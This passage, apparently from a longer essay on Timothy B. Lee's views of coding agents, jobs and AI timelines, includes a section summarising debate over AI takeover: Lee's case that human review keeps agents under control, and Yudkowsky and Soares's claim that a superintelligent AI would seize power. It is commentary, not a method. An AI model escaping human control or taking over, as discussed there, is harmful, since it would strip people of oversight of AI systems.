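METR's November results support him. METR asked models to design AI evaluations that its researchers could use, and the staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, came close to the required standard for designing evaluations, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it.

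Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is very large in ordinary work. Naam used data from inside OpenAI and Google to compare the length of real tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time with the length extrapolated from benchmark scores. The extrapolated length was 33 times the real one at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. Faisal gives the real lengths as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The extrapolation adds uncertainty, but agents probably fail at tasks this short more because of unclear goals and missing background knowledge than because their own work has filled the context window.

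Mathematics offers a contrasting case of very long work that a computer can check in full. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI covered the result in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Even at one token per line, it would be 17 times the length of a million-token context window.

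Lean removes much of the difficulty that length would otherwise cause. It rejects invalid steps immediately, so errors can't accumulate unnoticed. Once a smaller result is proved, later steps can use it without repeating the argument, and the model needs only the result's statement in its context window. The number of lines is also a poor measure of difficulty. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein reported that computer checks confirmed a version of only 76,000 lines, which had appeared five days after the original.

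The proof shows that an agent can produce work far longer than its context window if it can divide the work into parts and check each one. It doesn't show that attention works well over long texts, because this method doesn't require it to. Alpöge has also said he guided the approach until Claude overtook him near the end, and Lean can't check judgments such as which direction to take.

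## What does he think agents mean for jobs and the pace of AI progress?

Lee expects people to keep making judgments of this kind in ordinary work, so he doubts that coding agents will cost programmers their jobs. He also expects AI to keep improving without a fast takeoff, a scenario in which AI improves itself so quickly that it soon far exceeds human abilities. He has held both positions since 2025, though he has become less sure about other professions and more willing to consider that AI could surpass people.

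### Programming in English

In a June 2025 Understanding AI article on his test of seven coding agents, Lee argued that programmers will still be needed, because someone has to decide what software should do and explain it precisely enough for a computer to follow. He compared agents to compilers, which translate a programmer's code into the binary instructions a machine runs. Early programmers had to write out low-level operations such as "add" and "multiply". From the 1950s, languages such as Fortran and Cobol let them write higher-level instructions that the computer translated. Modern languages such as Python added large libraries of ready-made functions, so a few lines could do much more. Lee sees agents as the next step, in which the programmer writes English and the agent turns it into Python or C++.

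Lee watched Aaron Votre, a developer at the disaster recovery startup Bright Harbor, work with Claude Code. Votre gives the agent a file of guidelines that lists the software tools the company uses and what each is for. The file also contains the advice a new engineer would get, including details such as sorting aliases alphabetically. Lee explained that choosing components for a large project involves cost, security and compatibility with other software, and that even the best agents needed guidance on these choices. Votre also reviews the agent's plan before it starts, which can show him where his own instructions were unclear. Writing the guidelines and reviewing the plan both require a detailed understanding of the company's code, which a novice lacks.

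Votre is one enthusiastic user, and the claim that agents dramatically increased his productivity is his own estimate. A comment under the article also supports Lee's point. Its writer, who was over 81, had used ChatGPT to convert some of his old Windows programs to JavaScript, a language he had never learned. He credited his success to knowing in detail how the originals worked, which let him write precise prompts.

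The comparison with compilers is limited because an agent's output needs more checking. A compiler follows fixed rules, so programmers rarely need to read its output. An agent has to guess at whatever an English request leaves out, and someone has to check the guesses, though this work could shrink as agents become more reliable. Lee's argument is therefore stronger when applied to deciding what to build than to verifying the result.

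He extended the argument to law. Agents would help write briefs, revise contracts and review documents, but choosing their tasks and judging their work would take legal expertise. He expected them to be tools for lawyers rather than replacements "at least for the next few years".

### Programming work in 2026

Lee wrote this about agents that, according to Andrej Karpathy, barely worked before December 2025. In the February 2026 comment that Willison quoted, Karpathy said the newer models were better, stayed coherent for longer and were persistent enough to finish large tasks. He noted "a number of asterisks" but called the result extremely disruptive to the usual way of programming. These improvements made 2026 a harder test of Lee's argument than 2025.

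That same month Jack Dorsey, the head of the payments company Block, announced plans to lay off more than 4,000 workers, 40 percent of its staff, citing new AI tools. Matt Shumer, an author, had recently written in a viral essay that he was no longer needed for the technical work of his job and that other work done on computers would follow. Lee talked to more than a dozen programmers and managers to check Shumer's claims. In *Sorry skeptics, AI really is changing the programming profession* (2026), he concluded that Shumer was exaggerating. Agents did not consistently produce finished software from a single prompt, and people still had to make the main design decisions, write detailed instructions and verify the code.

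But Lee agreed that something big was happening. Jim Muller, a former Google manager who now writes software for two small companies, compared Claude Code to "a particularly reckless and nutty junior-level engineer" but found that it greatly increased his productivity. The manager of 20 programmers at a nonprofit estimated that their output had more than doubled in a year. He measured output by the number of pull requests, or proposed changes to the software, and doubling that number does not necessarily double the amount of useful software.

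Lee wrote that he did not know how soon language models would automate the work of lawyers or financial analysts. Eight months earlier, he had expected lawyers to keep their role for at least a few years.

In June he republished *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026), an essay by two Princeton computer scientists, and called it a "much-needed corrective" to fears of large-scale layoffs. The essay divides software work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering a result for which someone is accountable. Agents have mostly sped up the building. The essay cites a study of 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, in which agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30 percent more software releases.

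For the same reason, they consider the share of code written by AI almost irrelevant to jobs. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the production code merged there, according to The Automated Weekly's *Recursive AI Goes Public & The Backlash Gets Lawyers* (2026), and the head of Snap gave a figure of 65 percent for new code. But studies from before coding agents found that developers spent between 9 and 61 percent of their time coding. If coding took no time and nothing else changed, output would rise by about 10 percent at the low end of that range and by about 160 percent at the high end. Anthropic warned that verification and governance might become the bottleneck, which fits Lee's account of what programmers still do.

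This reasoning depends on people keeping the other two parts of the job. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that agents will take over more decisions as they improve, but they expect human judgment to move to higher-level questions as software becomes more complex. They also think that law and professional norms can keep people accountable for the result even if agents become reliable. These predictions are as much about institutions as technology, and a few months of data on releases cannot confirm them.

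The evidence on layoffs supports Lee more directly. Block had more than tripled its workforce during the pandemic and was under financial pressure, and a data scientist who left the company reported "very limited gains in productivity" from AI. New York State asks companies that give notice of mass layoffs whether AI played a part. By late May 2026, only one, Nespresso, had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Employers may underreport AI's role on an official form, but they seem to overstate it in public. In one survey, 59 percent of US hiring managers said they emphasized AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounded better than financial constraints.

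Programmers' employment has also held up. According to Slashdot, James Bessen, a professor at Boston University, found that the number of US software developers had reached a record 2.5 million after three years of AI use. But Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that software engineering employment is growing about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Both can be true, because a company can reduce its future workforce by hiring fewer people, without laying anyone off. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, finds no "AI jobs apocalypse" but some evidence that AI is reducing demand for young white-collar workers. Unemployment among new US graduates reached 5.6 percent in early 2026.

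Lee's argument that companies will still need programmers leaves largely open how many they will need and whether beginners will get a start. In his own examples, Votre gives Claude Code the advice he would give a new engineer, and Muller compares it to a junior engineer. If agents mainly do work that companies used to give to newcomers, experienced programmers could do well while fewer people enter the profession.

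In July, an OpenAI model beat top human programmers at a world coding competition. Kai Williams wrote in an Understanding AI headline that human programmers were not obsolete, "at least not yet". The contest tested the ability to write code, which is only part of a programmer's job. The organizers had already decided what the program must do, and Lee expects people to keep making those decisions.

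### How fast he expected progress to be

Lee doubts short AI timelines partly because of his experience covering self-driving cars. In January 2025, in *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, he compared the mood in the AI industry to the mood in the self-driving industry in 2018. In May 2018, Fiat Chrysler announced that Waymo would buy up to 62,000 minivans for its driverless fleet. Lee was excited because he had believed for about a year that the technology was close to large-scale use. But at the end of 2025, Waymo had about 2,500 vehicles in commercial service.

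But driverless taxis did arrive, and Waymo tripled its weekly rides in 2025, so the precedent suggests delay rather than failure. The comparison is also imperfect because software agents don't need factories. Nine months after its release, Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year.

In March 2025 the newsletter republished a more urgent article, *It's time to take AI job loss seriously*, from Slow Boring, the newsletter of Matthew Yglesias, a former colleague of Lee's at Vox. Yglesias argued that big change was coming and that policy needed to adjust. He began with earlier slumps, writing that the share of Americans aged 25 to 54 with a job fell from nearly 82 percent in the spring of 2000 to below 75 percent in the winter of 2009–10, and had recovered only to 77.1 percent four years later. Lee introduced the article warmly and praised Yglesias's work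 on national policy, but the argument is Yglesias's own.

By contrast, Lee's own next statement on the subject, *Three great articles on the modest pace of AI progress* (May 1, 2025), responded skeptically to AI 2027, in which a group of researchers and writers predicted that AI would dramatically change the world within three years. Lee recommended three articles explaining why there would be no fast takeoff in 2027. A reader could accept both his view and Yglesias's. The employment figures show that workers can suffer for years after an ordinary recession, so AI could cause serious job losses without a takeoff.

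Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, have since revised their forecasts. Their "Automated Coder" milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Coding agents had progressed faster than they expected. They now estimated that METR's time horizons were doubling about every four months, down from five and a half. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

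These revisions count against Lee's description of progress as modest, but not against his claim about 2027. Even the shorter forecasts put the Automated Coder after that year, and the forecasters judged that events were moving about 65 percent as fast as in their scenario. The milestone is also compatible with Lee's view of jobs. A company that would keep its agents over its engineers if forced to choose might still employ both, because they are more productive together.

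Other forecasters still disagree about what the progress means. In a July 2026 podcast episode, Wiblin (2026) called the gap between clean test problems and messy real work one of the four biggest unresolved questions about when AI will match people generally. Researchers were trying to measure that gap with experiments such as having AIs manage a real café and a shop, where they had to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists 14 common mistakes in such forecasts, including the assumption that AI research is just hill-climbing, or steady improvement in one direction. Lee prefers to test agents on his own errands because of the same distinction between clean and messy work.

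### Takeoff and superintelligence

In the mid-2025 Understanding AI article *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, Lee argued that organizations will keep having people review agents' proposals, because important decisions depend on context and values and are carried out at the speed of the physical world. He added at the end that he did not "really believe in fast takeoffs or superintelligence". One reader objected that the argument fails for anyone who expects AI to become capable enough, and that Lee should have stated his disbelief at the start. The objection is fair, because people who worry about losing control of AI mostly worry about systems far more capable than the ones he had in mind.

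Lee dealt with such systems more directly in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, his Understanding AI review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that a superintelligent AI would take over the world and kill everyone. He no longer dismissed the idea of superhuman AI. He did not know when AI would surpass human intelligence, but he expected enough progress over the next decade to make the question worth taking seriously, and he described skeptics as complacent if they thought it was too distant.

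His disagreement was now mainly about how much power intelligence brings. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligent AI could "crack the secrets of DNA" within a week and design new forms of life. Lee answered with an argument from their own book, where they say that developers grow AI models rather than design them, and that nobody, however clever, can predict the details of what such a process produces. Lee reasoned that living things also come from this kind of process, so even a superintelligent AI would have to test its designs in slow, error-prone experiments. He also thought the first superhuman AI would probably be only slightly smarter than the smartest people, and that rival companies would have similar models within months.

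Readers debated the need for experiments in the comments on an earlier Understanding AI article. One side argued that a million fast AI systems could design a rocket quickly, but somebody would still have to build and test it. A critic replied that engineers build new skyscrapers without first watching prototypes collapse, because they have data from earlier buildings. The critic added that an AI could outpace people without eliminating experiments if it needed few enough of them.

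This reply weakens Lee's case but doesn't defeat it, because biology is much harder to simulate than a skyscraper. His argument also applies less directly to AI research, where a fast takeoff would begin, because experiments there run on computers. They take time and expensive chips, but they don't have to wait for a factory or a living cell.

### His forecasts for 2026

Lee's latest known statement on takeoff is from the end of 2025, when the introduction to Understanding AI's 17 predictions said the newsletter expected neither an imminent collapse of an AI bubble nor a fast takeoff any time soon. His posts from June to early August 2026 dealt with other subjects. Two of his own predictions in the 2025 article are relevant to how quickly agents are changing the economy.

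Lee gave 90 percent odds that inflation-adjusted US economic output would grow no more than 3.5 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The AI 2027 scenario has output "ballooning" by the end of 2027, and he reasoned that if this were nearly right, signs of it should appear by late 2026. He expected data center construction to add only a fraction of one percent to output.

Lee's forecast of growth below 3.5 percent in 2026 would be weak evidence about takeoff even if it came true. By his figures, annual growth had exceeded 3.5 percent in the previous decade only during the recovery from Covid, in late 2021 and early 2022, so slower growth was likely on almost any view of AI. He acknowledged that AI 2027 made no specific prediction for 2026. The government's headline growth rate can't settle the forecast, because it converts a single quarter's growth into an annual pace, which can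 go well above 3.5 percent while growth over the whole year stays below.

Lee also gave 80 percent odds that OpenAI and Anthropic would both reach their revenue goals for 2026. OpenAI was aiming for $30 billion, up from about $13 billion in 2025, and Anthropic for $15 billion, up from about $4.7 billion. He thought businesses could automate much more of their work even if models stopped improving. By early 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue, which projects current sales over a full year, had reached the $10 billion range, according to AI Futures Project. The forecast remains open until both companies have their full-year totals.

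The two predictions are compatible. The revenue goals add up to $45 billion, about 0.15 percent of the roughly $30 trillion US economy, so both companies could grow very quickly without much visible effect on national output. In the comments on Understanding AI, one reader thought $45 billion was far too little for a market Lee had described as so hot, given how much companies were investing in AI.

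Kai Williams made the article's prediction about agents' abilities, giving 55 percent odds that the best models would complete 20-hour software tasks half the time, on METR's measure. Isaac King, a reader, opened play-money prediction markets on all the article's predictions and plans to settle them based on what the newsletter publishes at the end of the year.
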